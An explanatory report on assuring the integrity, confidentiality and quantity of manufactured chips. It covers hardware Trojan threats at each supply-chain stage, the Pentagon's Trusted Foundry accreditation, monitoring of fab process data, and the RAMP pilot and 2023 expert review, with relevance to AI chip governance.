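# Assuring Chip Manufacturing Through Monitoring, Controls and Audits

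## How chips are made and what assurance has to show

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wiring between them. Advanced chips have many billions of transistors. Most companies that design advanced chips have them made in another company's factory, often in another country, and the finished circuits are too small and too numerous for the customer to check one by one. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a chip is what its maker claims. Military buyers have sought it for decades. Regulators, and governments that may one day sign treaties on AI, now have reason to want it too, because several proposals for governing AI work by governing the chips it runs on.

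Conventional monitoring and controls are methods of assurance that require no change to the chip's design: vetting staff, restricting access to rooms and files, keeping records, running cameras, testing finished chips, taking samples apart, and auditing all of this. Engineers can also build security features into the chip, such as a circuit that stops the chip from working without a valid license. Such a feature provides assurance only if the factory made it as designed, so it cannot replace checks on the factory.

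Buyers most fear a hardware Trojan, which is a deliberate, hidden and harmful change to a chip's circuits. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for a German government cybersecurity agency, exclude accidental faults from the definition and include changes that remove or bypass circuitry as well as ones that add it. A Trojan might leak data, cause a failure or slow the chip down. Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world case, and John Hallman of the design software firm Siemens EDA said much the same in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, a trade-press article from soon after the US CHIPS Act of 2022. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that Trojans don't occur, because a company that found one would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Without confirmed cases, researchers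 test their detection methods on Trojans they built themselves, and nobody knows how closely those resemble a real attacker's.

### From specification to delivery

An AI processor from NVIDIA, the leading designer of such chips, starts as a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. The design company holds this document. A weakness slipped into the specification is unusually hard to detect, because every later check compares the chip with a design that already contains it. Sisejkovic and colleagues assume that the specification is sound.

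Engineers then describe the circuit in a specialized programming language, and software converts the description into a netlist, which lists every logic gate and the connections between them. Most companies buy some ready-made blocks from other firms and use other firms' design software, so employees, block suppliers and software suppliers all have some opportunity to alter what the circuit does. Matthew Hicks, who researches hardware attacks at Virginia Tech, told Semiconductor Engineering that inserting a Trojan is a lot easier at this stage than at the factory.

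The next step is to produce the layout file, which describes the geometry of every transistor and wire. Some designers do this in-house. Others send the netlist, or even the original text, to an external design house, which then has the whole design in a form that is easy to read and change. The design house usually also adds test circuitry, which gives access to the chip's internal signals. Designers often encrypt or destroy that access after testing so that it cannot leak secrets.

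The layout goes to a foundry, a company whose fabs (chip factories) make chips that others have designed. According to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity Integrity of Hardware Supply Chains*, the foundry then uses the layout file to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the design. Sometimes a separate mask house makes them. Any alteration to a mask appears on every chip printed with it. Foundries adjust the shapes to suit their own processes before making the masks, so the masks differ from the approved layout even without tampering, and a checker has to distinguish these adjustments from unapproved changes.

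Over several months and many hundreds of steps, the fab builds up the circuits on wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips. Wafers move through the fab in batches called lots. NVIDIA's wafers come from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, according to the *Business* chapter of its February 2026 annual filing. During these months the foundry controls the layout, the masks, the machines, the wafers, and the process data, meaning the measurements and logs that the fab records as it works. It could swap a mask, depart from the agreed recipe for a layer, or run wafers that no customer ordered. Sisejkovic and colleagues assume in their threat model that the foundry works without any restriction or control by the design's owner, which monitoring and audits are meant to change.

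When the wafers are finished, probes touch each die (one chip, still on the wafer) and run signals through it to sort the working ones from the rest. The share that works is the yield. Whoever runs the tester could pass a bad die, or write off a good one as scrap and keep it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, calls testing a security-critical stage because a corrupt tester can let through whatever somebody else inserted earlier. Honest testing also misses many accidental defects, which nobody designed to evade it. According to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, the number of defective chips that escape factory testing is ten or more times the industry's targets, across all types of computing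 chip in data centers.

A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into dies and mounts the working ones with their memory and connections. NVIDIA buys the memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package its final products. The circuits are fixed in silicon by this stage, but a packager could still add or substitute a part. In their threat studies, Rekhi and colleagues count only changes to the circuits inside the chip as Trojans, so they find no opportunity to insert one once packaging starts, while Sisejkovic and colleagues also count changes to the package.

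Before a chip can prove its identity or check signed software, someone has to load secret keys into it, a step called provisioning. The company that does this holds the keys at least briefly and could copy them. A copied key may let a fake pass as genuine even if no transistor has been altered. Some designers also lock the circuit itself, so that it works only with the right key. Rekhi and colleagues point out that anyone who learns the key to such a chip has the whole design.

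The chip passes through server makers and distributors on its way to a data center, and at each handover someone could swap it or send it elsewhere. The defense is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item and when. Governments have started to intervene in delivery. A February 2026 US license lets NVIDIA ship small amounts of its H200 chip to particular customers in China if the chips are first inspected in the United States.

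Experts differ somewhat on which step is weakest. Rekhi and colleagues score Trojans from 0 to 10, with 10 for a conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (the firm that combines the design blocks). The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so they consider a malicious designer the greater danger. Sisejkovic and colleagues assume the design's owner is honest and rank external design houses and foundries as the highest risks. In Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), a US panel of 27 experts judged mask and wafer fabrication less risky than design, testing and configuration. These rankings rest on judgments about who has access and knowledge, because there are no confirmed Trojans to count. By any of them, a check confined to the fab would miss a good part of the problem.

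### Why so few companies make advanced chips

A fab for leading-edge chips costs well over ten billion dollars, and its owner has to keep re-equipping it. A foundry can spread that cost over many customers' orders, which a single designer mostly cannot do. In its filing, NVIDIA gives the usual reason for owning no fabs: using outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing lets it avoid many of the costs and risks of running factories and focus on design, quality and customers.

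The same costs have reduced the number of foundries. The industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, by a length such as 28 nm, with smaller numbers indicating smaller features. Three companies make chips at 2 nm, the newest node on the market. Intel and Samsung had devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast TSMC's first for the third quarter. TSMC was already earning revenue from the node by the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Across all nodes, TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market that quarter, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Those shares include many cheap chips for televisions and power supplies, so they are only a rough guide to AI hardware. However, TrendForce also found that orders for AI processors kept TSMC's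 3 nm and 5/4 nm lines full.

Chip manufacturing is also geographically concentrated. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) places the leading high-volume makers in Taiwan and South Korea, and puts the US share of world chip manufacturing at 12% by sales, down from 37% in 1990. This concentration helps an inspecting party, meaning the side that wants assurance from a manufacturer, because it would have few leading-edge sites to watch. But it would have almost nowhere else to buy if it lost trust in one of them, and one compromised foundry could affect a large part of the world's AI chips.

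### Integrity, confidentiality and quantity

A "secure" chip supply may refer to integrity, confidentiality or quantity. Integrity means that a chip does what its approved design specifies and nothing else. Confidentiality means that the design stayed secret from anyone not authorized to see it. Quantity means that the manufacturer made the number of chips it declared and delivered them to the destinations it declared.

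Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others. A thief who copies a layout file breaks confidentiality but doesn't alter the chips. A design can contain a Trojan even if no outsider has ever seen it. A fab can make flawless chips and keep every secret, yet still run wafers that appear in no record.

Mixing up the claims has confused policy debates. The Pentagon (the US defense department, called the Department of War since September 2025) spent years arguing over two ways of buying chips it could rely on. Victoria Coleman, then chief scientist of the Air Force, told Aviation Today that this was a false choice. She said the older scheme, Trusted Foundry, protects classified information during fabrication, while the newer, data-based one addresses the chip's integrity over its whole life.

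Integrity and confidentiality can also conflict. To confirm that a chip matches its design, a checker needs the design and perhaps the fab's process data, and companies guard both closely. Even an honest count of good dies reveals the yield to anyone who also knows how many wafers went in. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, suggest addressing this conflict with neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data.

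### Who might be cheating

The easiest adversary to deal with is an outsider, or one employee acting alone. The manufacturer also wants to catch this person, so the inspecting party can use the manufacturer's records, cameras and managers as sources. Sisejkovic and colleagues score the impact of a Trojan as I = τ × δ, where τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one, and δ is 1 without direct access to the design and 2 with it. A Trojan inserted by a rogue employee with direct access therefore scores 2 at the design owner's own premises and 4 at an untrusted foundry. The formula assumes that a trusted workplace reduces the impact, so it isn't evidence that it does. The reasoning is still sensible, because other people in a trusted workplace are more likely to notice tampering, which limits what the culprit can try. Moving production home does not eliminate the problem. Hicks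 told Semiconductor Engineering that it would be unrealistic to expect an American fab to be free of spies or of staff who can be pressured.

A dishonest manufacturer is much harder to guard against, because it produces most of the evidence. It writes the logs, owns the cameras, employs the vetted staff and may choose which chips an inspector sees. It still risks exposure, because suppliers, test houses and packagers see parts of its work, employees talk, and courts in its own country can order a search. Customers who find out will leave if they can.

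A state that controls the manufacturer can remove most of those fears. It can order several companies to cooperate, and cooperation between stages raises the scores of Rekhi and colleagues because each participant brings access or knowledge that the others lack. It can also silence staff, issue false papers, keep inspectors out or build an undeclared second fab. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, because one insertion at the design, packaging or foundry stage spreads through a whole production run. Its standard against states is that tampering should leave traces that inspections, cross-sections of chips or inconsistencies in a register can later reveal, which is a lower standard than prevention. The model for this standard is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate.

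A method can only be judged against a specific claim and a specific adversary. A camera over the wafer store provides good evidence about quantity if the concern is an employee stealing wafers. It provides poor evidence if the manufacturer controls the recordings, and none about a fab that a state has kept hidden. In all three cases, it provides almost no evidence about integrity.

### What AI rules would need

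Proposals for governing AI through its hardware raise these questions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections that would confirm a cap on the number of chips, which is a quantity claim, and that the fab makes only authorized designs, which depends on integrity. It also lists checks that new AI chips contain their built-in governance mechanisms to specification. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one such mechanism, a block of circuitry that uses cryptography to check whether a license is authentic. Existing fabs could make the block because it needs only standard circuit components, but a fab could also deliberately weaken it. That would defeat the license requirement for every chip in the run, and the regulator might find out only when a chip ran without a license.

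Rival states drafting a treaty have to plan for the hardest adversary from the start, since each side may suspect that the other controls the companies under inspection. Ilhan and colleagues reviewed the available countermeasures with such agreements in mind and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm.

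## Vetted people and accredited factories

The oldest way to gain assurance about a chip is to choose who makes it and control the building where they work. The main example is the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program, which began in 2004. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a small Pentagon agency in California, now runs it. The official definition of trust, on DMEA's *Trusted Access Program Office* page, is confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip, and it does not include testing the chip.

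### How a supplier gets accredited

DMEA writes the criteria, accredits suppliers against them and reviews each accreditation every year. It accredits individual sites for particular services, not whole companies. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists a GlobalFoundries plant in Vermont as accredited to make masks, process wafers and act as a broker, and two General Dynamics sites as accredited only to design chips and act as brokers. DMEA also accredits test houses and packaging plants, as well as foundries. A buyer who wants accreditation to cover a chip from design to delivery needs an accredited supplier at every step, or an accredited broker who arranges them.

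*Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024), an article defending the program, says the accreditation model allows only companies that are fully owned and operating in the "five-eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This ownership rule excludes TSMC and Samsung regardless of their security.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then decides, at DMEA's request, whether to clear the facility and its staff. A personnel clearance is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may handle classified information. A facility clearance is the equivalent for a company and its premises.

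DMEA also looks at how the site controls its work. Chesebrough (2024), an outreach contractor for the program, lists a quality management system, a configuration management system (which controls which version of a design or recipe is in use) and a chain-of-custody plan with written procedures. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023), an earlier set of slides, describes what custody involves. The supplier documents how it acquires, transfers, handles and disposes of materials and components, logs the materials and the people, and keeps the work within somebody's line of sight. If staff follow these rules, a missing mask, wafer or die should show up as a gap in the log.

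These controls give good evidence about custody and secrecy, but less direct evidence about integrity. A cleared engineer with permission to work on a mask could still tamper with it, and the log would correctly record that an authorized person had handled it. Vetting makes such an engineer less likely, and having colleagues watch makes tampering riskier, but nobody has measured by how much.

The highest grade of accreditation is Category 1A, which Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory with its own accredited foundry, describes as requiring the most stringent protection measures. Sandia's accreditation covers both classified and unclassified chips. However, not every wafer in a Category 1A fab gets Category 1A protection. GlobalFoundries (2023) offers customers its own in-house protections, stricter handling for export-controlled designs, or the full accredited process.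 A buyer therefore needs to know how the fab handled a particular order, not just whether the fab is accredited.

A fab needs a new accreditation when its owner changes, but this can be quick. SkyWater Technology (2017) announced Category 1A status for its Minnesota fab within two weeks of the company's founding. The site had first earned the status in 2010, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*, so DMEA presumably had little to examine beyond the new ownership.

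### Which chips the rule covers

The obligation to use these suppliers comes from Pentagon instruction 5200.44, first issued in 2012 and now in force as *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). Military buyers must use an accredited supplier for chips that are custom-designed and custom-made for an "applicable system", or tailored to a specific military use. Applicable systems include national security systems, nuclear weapons and the networks that command them, missile defense, and any other system that officials judge critical to a military or intelligence mission. When no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned can approve an unaccredited one after considering the risks.

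Most military chips fall outside the rule because they are ordinary commercial products. A participant at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) said that off-the-shelf parts make up the majority of the microelectronics in the Pentagon's mission-critical systems. According to the same proceedings, upwards of 50% of Air Force maintenance parts originate in the gray market, outside the maker's authorized channels. Both statements are a decade old and neither comes with a published count, but the rule's scope has not changed. The custom-chip rule would not apply if the Pentagon bought a standard AI processor from NVIDIA.

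Even for custom chips, compliance has been patchy. The instruction binds the Pentagon's offices but not its contractors, so each office has to write the requirement into its contracts, as Chesebrough explains. One workshop participant called lax enforcement by those offices one of the biggest problems. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) found that the Pentagon has often waived the requirement because of cost or schedule, and that many contractors have been able to get around it. A waiver may be sensible in a given case, but it makes the Pentagon's trusted-supplier requirement a poor guide to where a particular chip was made.

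### From a government fab to GlobalFoundries

Before 2004, the US government had tried owning its own chip factory. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, opened a plant in 1990 on secured federal land and hired National Semiconductor to run it. The plant had no commercial customers to share its costs, so it became too expensive to operate and upgrade, and its technology became obsolete.

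The NSA and the Pentagon then turned to a commercial fab. In January 2004 the Pentagon issued interim guidance that its most critical systems should use only trusted foundries for custom chips, and the government signed a ten-year arrangement with IBM. According to Glum, one contract bought access to a US fab that was then state of the art, including shared wafers that carried several projects at once, and another paid for security. From about 2007 DMEA also accredited other companies, which could use the status to bid for government work but received no guaranteed orders.

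The arrangement depended on IBM wanting to keep making chips, but its chip factories were losing money, and in 2014 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries to take them. GlobalFoundries' main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates, so the US government had to rebuild the legal basis for trusting its chip supplier. The US committee that reviews foreign investments let the sale go through in 2015 on condition that the trusted work continue in a US subsidiary under a proxy board of US citizens whom the US government had approved.

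In 2016 the NSA, which had helped found the program, handed its part to DMEA. A Pentagon representative told the National Academies workshop that the NSA planned to rely on its own testing and verification skills for its chips. The NSA was therefore moving, at least in part, from vetting manufacturers to checking the chips themselves.

In 2018 GlobalFoundries made the next decision that the Pentagon could not control. It stopped developing processes smaller than 12 nm because continuing would have required billions of dollars in new investment. The Pentagon kept the company as a supplier, and in September 2023 awarded it a ten-year contract that allows, but does not require, the Pentagon to spend up to $3.1 billion. The initial award was $17.3 million.

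### Why the newest fabs stay outside

The most advanced publicly known accredited process is GlobalFoundries' 12 nm line in Malta, New York. Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reported its Category 1A accreditation. That line is generations behind the 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines that make most leading AI processors, so if a regulator required those processors to come from a fab with this accreditation, no known fab could make them.

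The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) reports Pentagon officials' reasons for this gap. A leading-edge fab needs engineers with such specialized skills that it has to recruit worldwide, and many of the people it hires could not get a US clearance. A fab that hired only people eligible for clearance would fall behind its competitors, so commercial pressure leaves the accredited foundries with increasingly obsolete technology.

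Special handling also costs money. In an ordinary fab, automated equipment carries many customers' lots from machine to machine. Restricting who may approach some of those lots, watching them and keeping separate logs interrupts production, and a fab makes money by running continuously. Under the security contract with IBM, the government had to pay for this on top of the wafers. But automation may also help, since fewer people touch the wafers and so fewer need vetting. Glum believes that updated procedures could give enough trust inside a commercial fab with a "light touch" and little overhead, but does not estimate the cost.

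The Pentagon is also too small a customer to insist. Government buyers account for about 2% of world chip demand, according to industry figures in Chesebrough's slides. If the Pentagon spent up to the ceiling of its GlobalFoundries contract in equal yearly amounts, it would pay $310 million a year. TrendForce put world foundry revenue at nearly $53.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone, so the contract would make up roughly 0.15% of the market. A foundry with full order books has little reason to reorganize its workforce for so small a customer.

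### The delayed replacement

In May 2020 a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The office wanted state-of-the-art chips from commercial fabs, so it proposed a new approach, called quantifiable assurance, in which it would assume that nothing it bought was safe until somebody had validated it. For each custom chip, the buying office would analyze the threats, plan countermeasures, justify any remaining risk, and submit all of this for independent evaluation. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* notes that the approach does not require classified facilities or cleared staff.

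The officials also made an argument about secrecy. Designers can now leave the sensitive functions of some chips unprogrammed until after manufacture, so the fab never sees them. In 2019 the State Department clarified that such a chip is not subject to its munitions export rules while all its defense-specific parts remain unprogrammed. This weakens the case for using a cleared fab to keep secrets, but it doesn't address integrity, because a fab could still tamper with the circuits it makes.

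A December 2019 law required the Pentagon to establish security standards for its chip supply by January 1, 2021, and to apply them to purchases from January 2023. The DoD Inspector General found that the research office had missed the first deadline and was still drafting the standards in October 2021. Officials blamed a late start in July 2020, the pandemic and staff turnover. The office had wanted the NSA as co-leader to analyze threats, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. It did draft guidance that defines three levels of hardware assurance. The laboratories that would support the new method also had too little capacity, and the official in charge of microelectronics lacked the authority to decide whose requests came first.

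The Pentagon accepted the Inspector General's recommendations but disputed the account. A deputy under secretary wrote that nobody could plan a transition until the new method was shown to protect chips well enough. The research office added that it had never meant the method to replace accreditation, and that using an accredited supplier would count as one of the countermeasures. The Inspector General replied by citing the office's earlier documents, which referred to replacing "outdated security protocols" and phasing out trusted certification. Those documents make the Inspector General's reading hard to dismiss, and the office seems to have changed its position once it saw how hard the new method was to prove. The evaluation is evidence of a slow bureaucracy but not of insecure chips, because it did not judge whether either method works.

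The replacement policy was still a draft in January 2023, according to slides by Rink (2023). The Pentagon issued it in June 2025, after five years of argument, as instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025). The instruction keeps accredited suppliers as the route for custom chips when such suppliers are available. It also allows "evidence-based assurance", which draws on evidence such as test results and security features, and risk-based methods that the head of a service or agency approves.

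As of late 2026 the program is still running, and DMEA lists accrediting trusted suppliers among its goals. In September 2023 there were 83 suppliers, including 16 foundries, with 193 accredited services in nine areas, according to Chesebrough's slides. These numbers will have changed since, because DMEA reviews accreditations every year. The Pentagon is relying on Intel for leading-edge chips and awarded it $3 billion in 2024 for a project called Secure Enclave. Intel's 2 nm process could close much of the gap, but Blessing warns that the Pentagon has no good plan if Intel changes course for commercial reasons, as IBM and GlobalFoundries did.

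### The case for keeping the program

Defenders of accreditation say that critics judge it by the wrong standard, because many weapons don't need the newest chips. They need a few hundred or a few thousand of an older chip, and they need it for decades, long after commercial customers have stopped buying it. Suppliers often delay or refuse such orders because they are so small. The Trusted Foundry contract gives the Pentagon priority access, and combining several projects on one wafer makes small orders affordable. Glum considers the accredited processes a good match for what current weapons programs use.

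The defenders' best argument is probably that vetting helps keep designs secret. Under the program, classified layouts up to the Secret level go only to cleared people in cleared buildings. Testing a finished chip may reveal tampering, but it can't undo a factory employee's copying of the design. Vetting the people who see the layout is therefore hard to replace when a chip's secrets are in the circuit itself and can't be added after manufacture.

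Glum also points out that accreditation vets suppliers before production starts, whereas reviewing every part afterwards could delay a weapons program by years. He adds that in more than 15 years no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier. That record deserves less weight than he gives it. Ordinary commercial foundries have an equally clean public record, so it doesn't show that accredited fabs are safer. The program also puts most of its effort into preventing tampering and seldom takes chips apart to look for it, so malicious parts may have gone undetected.

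### Why clearances do not transfer to a rival state

A security clearance depends on powers that a government has at home. The government can check an applicant's records, interview former colleagues, ask about foreign contacts, and prosecute people who lie or betray its trust. The United States and China could do almost none of this for engineers at fabs on each other's territory. Even a thorough investigation would not solve the main problem, which is that an honest engineer is still subject to the host state's laws and may have to obey if its security services order a change to a chip and forbid anyone to mention it.

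The host state could offer to vet the staff itself, but it would select for loyalty to the host. That is the wrong quality for the inspecting party, because loyal staff are the most likely to carry out a secret order and keep quiet about it. The vetting would still protect against thieves and saboteurs, whom both sides want to stop.

GlobalFoundries shows how much legal support the method needs, even between friendly countries. Its investor was from the United Arab Emirates, which was on good terms with the United States, and its fabs were on US soil, yet the US government still insisted on the proxy board. It could enforce that demand because the plants, staff and contracts were all under US law. It could not do the same for a fab in a rival state. Glum would extend accreditation to close allies outside the five countries, which might in time bring in leading-edge plants in Taiwan or South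 Korea. That would help the Pentagon buy better chips, but it would not help with a treaty between adversaries.

The procedures are easier to apply in a rival's plant than the clearances. An inspecting party could ask any fab to log who handled each mask, restrict access to the rooms where masks are stored, and account for every wafer, including scrap. In an accredited US plant, the buyer believes those logs largely because its own government has vetted the people who write them. An inspecting party in a rival's plant would have to check the logs against other evidence.

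## Checking the factory's own production data

A modern fab measures its wafers throughout production, because one badly adjusted machine can ruin weeks of work before anyone tests a finished chip. This process data is far more detailed than the custody logs that accredited suppliers keep, and fabs already collect it for commercial reasons. An outsider with access to it could look for signs of tampering without having to vet the staff.

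### What a fab records

Each machine logs the settings it used on each lot, such as temperature, gas flow and time. Instruments on the production line then check the result. *Inspection*, an equipment description from the German research institute Fraunhofer ENAS, lists optical and electron microscopes that measure the size and shape of features, and surface inspections that find particles and other defects. *Inline Metrology and Data*, also from the institute, describes linking these measurements to the production settings. If a layer comes out too thin, engineers can look up which machine deposited it and what was unusual about that run.

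The fab's software also records where each lot went, when it arrived and how long it waited. Some fabs track individual wafers too. Microtronic (2024), a supplier of inspection equipment, describes a technique in which sorting machines shuffle the wafers in a lot at several steps while software records each wafer's slot. If five wafers have a low yield and were in neighboring slots in only one machine, that machine probably caused the problem. Without shuffling, they would have been neighbors in every machine, so their positions wouldn't help identify the faulty one.

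The fab runs electrical tests on the wafers at the end of the line. Fabs already share some of this information with customers. McIntyre (2024) says in *The Importance of Secure Data Sharing* that fabs can now give chip designers defect locations, patterns in the in-line measurements, and comparisons of wafer tests with the packaged chip's performance. This is a commercial precedent for sharing process data with outsiders, although the fab decides what to share.

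### How process control raises an alarm

A fab takes too many measurements for anyone to read them all, so software compares each one with preset limits. Suppose a layer should be 100 nm thick, and past wafers have varied around that figure with a standard deviation, or sigma, of 1 nm. Engineers commonly set the limits at three sigma on each side. A layer thinner than 97 nm or thicker than 103 nm then raises an alarm, and somebody investigates. If the measurements follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them will fall outside the limits even when nothing is wrong.

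Even that low rate produces many false alarms, because each lot goes through many checks. With 1,000 independent checks, an untampered lot raises 1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7 false alarms on average. The chance that it raises none is 0.9973 to the power of 1,000, or about 7%, so an inspector who treated any alarm as grounds for suspicion would suspect about 93% of untampered lots. If the fab made 1,000 lots and someone had tampered with one of them, the inspector would have to sort through about 2,700 false alarms to find it. In practice the checks are not independent, because one drifting machine can push many measurements out of range. The average is still 2.7, but the alarms come in clusters.

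Wider limits reduce the false alarms but also make tampering harder to catch. For an untampered lot to have only a 1% chance of raising any alarm, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, which means limits of about 4.4 sigma. If tampering shifts one measurement by three sigma on average, the original limits would catch it half the time, and the wider limits only about 8% of the time.

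Engineers also choose their measurements to find faulty machines, not deliberate changes. Fabs usually measure only some wafers in a lot, and only some places on each wafer. A change that leaves all those measurements within their normal range raises no alarm.

### Looking for tampering in the records

An outsider would check the same data for signs of tampering. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) gives several examples. An unexpected delay might mean someone had an opportunity to tamper with the lot. Settings that differ from those used on other lots might mean the fab gave this customer's wafers special treatment. Extra wafers might mean the fab was making chips without permission. A reviewer could also compare the lot's history with the agreed recipe and ask about any step the recipe doesn't include.

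All of these signs have common innocent causes. Lots wait when a machine breaks down or a more urgent order goes first. Fabs redo a printing step that went wrong, which puts an extra step in the record. A small military order may get unusual handling just because it is small. A reviewer therefore has to combine signs. A two-day delay means little by itself, but it deserves an explanation if one layer's measurements then shift on the same wafers.

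*Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) matches particular records to the threats they could reveal. For example, it lists the depth to which a machine etched a layer as possible evidence of a Trojan. It also lists the running time and file size of the software that adjusts the layout before mask-making, presumably because extra shapes in the layout would increase both. These are proposals, and each would need testing in a working fab.

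Comparing lots with each other can reveal only a lot that was processed differently from the rest. If the fab used an altered mask from the start, every lot would contain the same change and none would stand out. To find such a change, a reviewer has to compare the wafers with the approved design. The patent *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to do this. Software builds a three-dimensional image of the chip from its layout file and another from the fab's in-line measurements, then compares the two to detect swapped or added masks.

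### Quantifiable assurance and the RAMP pilot

The Pentagon's quantifiable assurance effort tried to make checks like these a routine part of buying custom chips. It grew out of a program to develop military GPS receivers, which needed a chip more advanced than any accredited fab could make. Officials refused to exempt the program from the accreditation rule, so its managers analyzed the threats and proposed other protections, which the Pentagon eventually approved. According to Coleman, the managers took more than two years to get access to the technology.

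The main trial was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes, or RAMP. Microsoft led its second phase, in which BAE designed two chips and Raytheon designed a third. Intel made two of the three and GlobalFoundries made the other. Design work began in November 2021, and the fabs finished the wafers by May 2023. The pilot tested only the lowest of the three assurance levels defined in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), and it did not cover packaging.

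Most encouragingly, the pilot needed almost no new measurements, because designers and fabs already recorded everything the draft standard required except the country of origin. Both design teams and both foundries handed over the data. Coleman attributes most of the extra effort to the project being new and expects later designs to need less.

Reviewing the data was harder. Suppliers compiled it by hand, in formats that varied by company. License terms restricted some purchased circuit blocks to reviewers the supplier had approved by name, and some software companies wanted nondisclosure agreements before anyone could look at their tools' output. In the GPS program, similar restrictions left critical blocks out of the design files, so government reviewers could not fully rebuild and check the design. There was also so much data that reviewers mostly examined one type at a time. They expected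 to learn much more by comparing types, but found this very difficult without automation.

The pilot found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. Coleman reported before the assessment of the manufacturing data was finished. Two red teams, groups that look for weaknesses as an attacker would, briefed the review, but Coleman gives no detection rate for tampering in the fab. The pilot therefore showed that commercial foundries could supply the records, but it did not show that reviewers could use them to detect a tampered lot.

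Timing was another problem, because a warning is most useful while the wafers are still in the fab and engineers can stop the lot and examine it. Coleman notes that a later warning could seriously affect a program's cost and schedule. The buyer might have to choose between scrapping months of work and accepting chips it can't fully explain.

### The 2023 panel review

A congressional committee had ordered the review in July 2022. The committee considered data checks more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries, because commercial chipmakers already relied on them for quality control. It also worried that the Pentagon's demand for proof before any transition was creating an "insurmountable hurdle". Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, chaired a panel of 27 experts from government, military contractors, the chip industry and universities. The panel split into five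 groups, covering standards, threats, Trusted Foundry, implementation and the status of quantifiable assurance. It met four times in person, heard briefings, some classified, and reported its consensus in August 2023.

The review therefore summarizes expert judgment rather than reporting an experiment. The panel had unusually good access and expertise, including specialists from the NSA and Sandia, but some members' employers had a stake in the result. Microsoft, Intel, Synopsys, Raytheon and Zero ASIC had employees on the panel, and Microsoft lists the other four as collaborators on the pilot. These ties don't discredit the findings, several of which are unfavorable to the pilot, but they are a reason to want outside evidence for the panel's confidence in commercial fabs.

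The panel found that nobody can quantify assurance, and called the name "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer. The likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's skill, the value of the target, the weaknesses available and the consequences of being caught, and a buyer has no reliable figures for these. A fab can calculate how often an untampered lot will trigger an alarm, but not the chance that a lot with no alarms is free of tampering, because it doesn't know how often people tamper or what traces they would leave.

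Instead, the panel recommended what safety engineers call an assurance case, a document that makes a claim about a product, gives the evidence and argument for it, and states the assumptions. A buyer can then dispute a particular assumption, such as that the person who wrote a log was honest. A numerical score could conceal that assumption.

The panel also ranked the stages of production by risk. The table gives its ratings for the integrity of custom chips.

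| Stage | Likelihood of compromise | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High |
| Checking the design | Medium | Medium-high |
| Making masks | Low | Medium-low |
| Making wafers | Low | Medium-low |
| Packaging | High | High |
| Testing finished chips | High | High |
| Configuration and programming | High | High |

The panel considered the consequences of a compromise high at every stage, so its risk ratings differ only by likelihood. It called mask and wafer fabrication the least vulnerable part of a state-of-the-art chip's life, because an adversary would have extreme difficulty changing the chip or the process without detection. It advised the Pentagon to put new money into the other stages, where the risk is higher and the Pentagon has more influence over the work. The ratings assume the protections now available, so they do not justify removing any. The review focused on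 recent digital chips, roughly those below 12 nm, and the ranking may not apply to older fabs with less automation.

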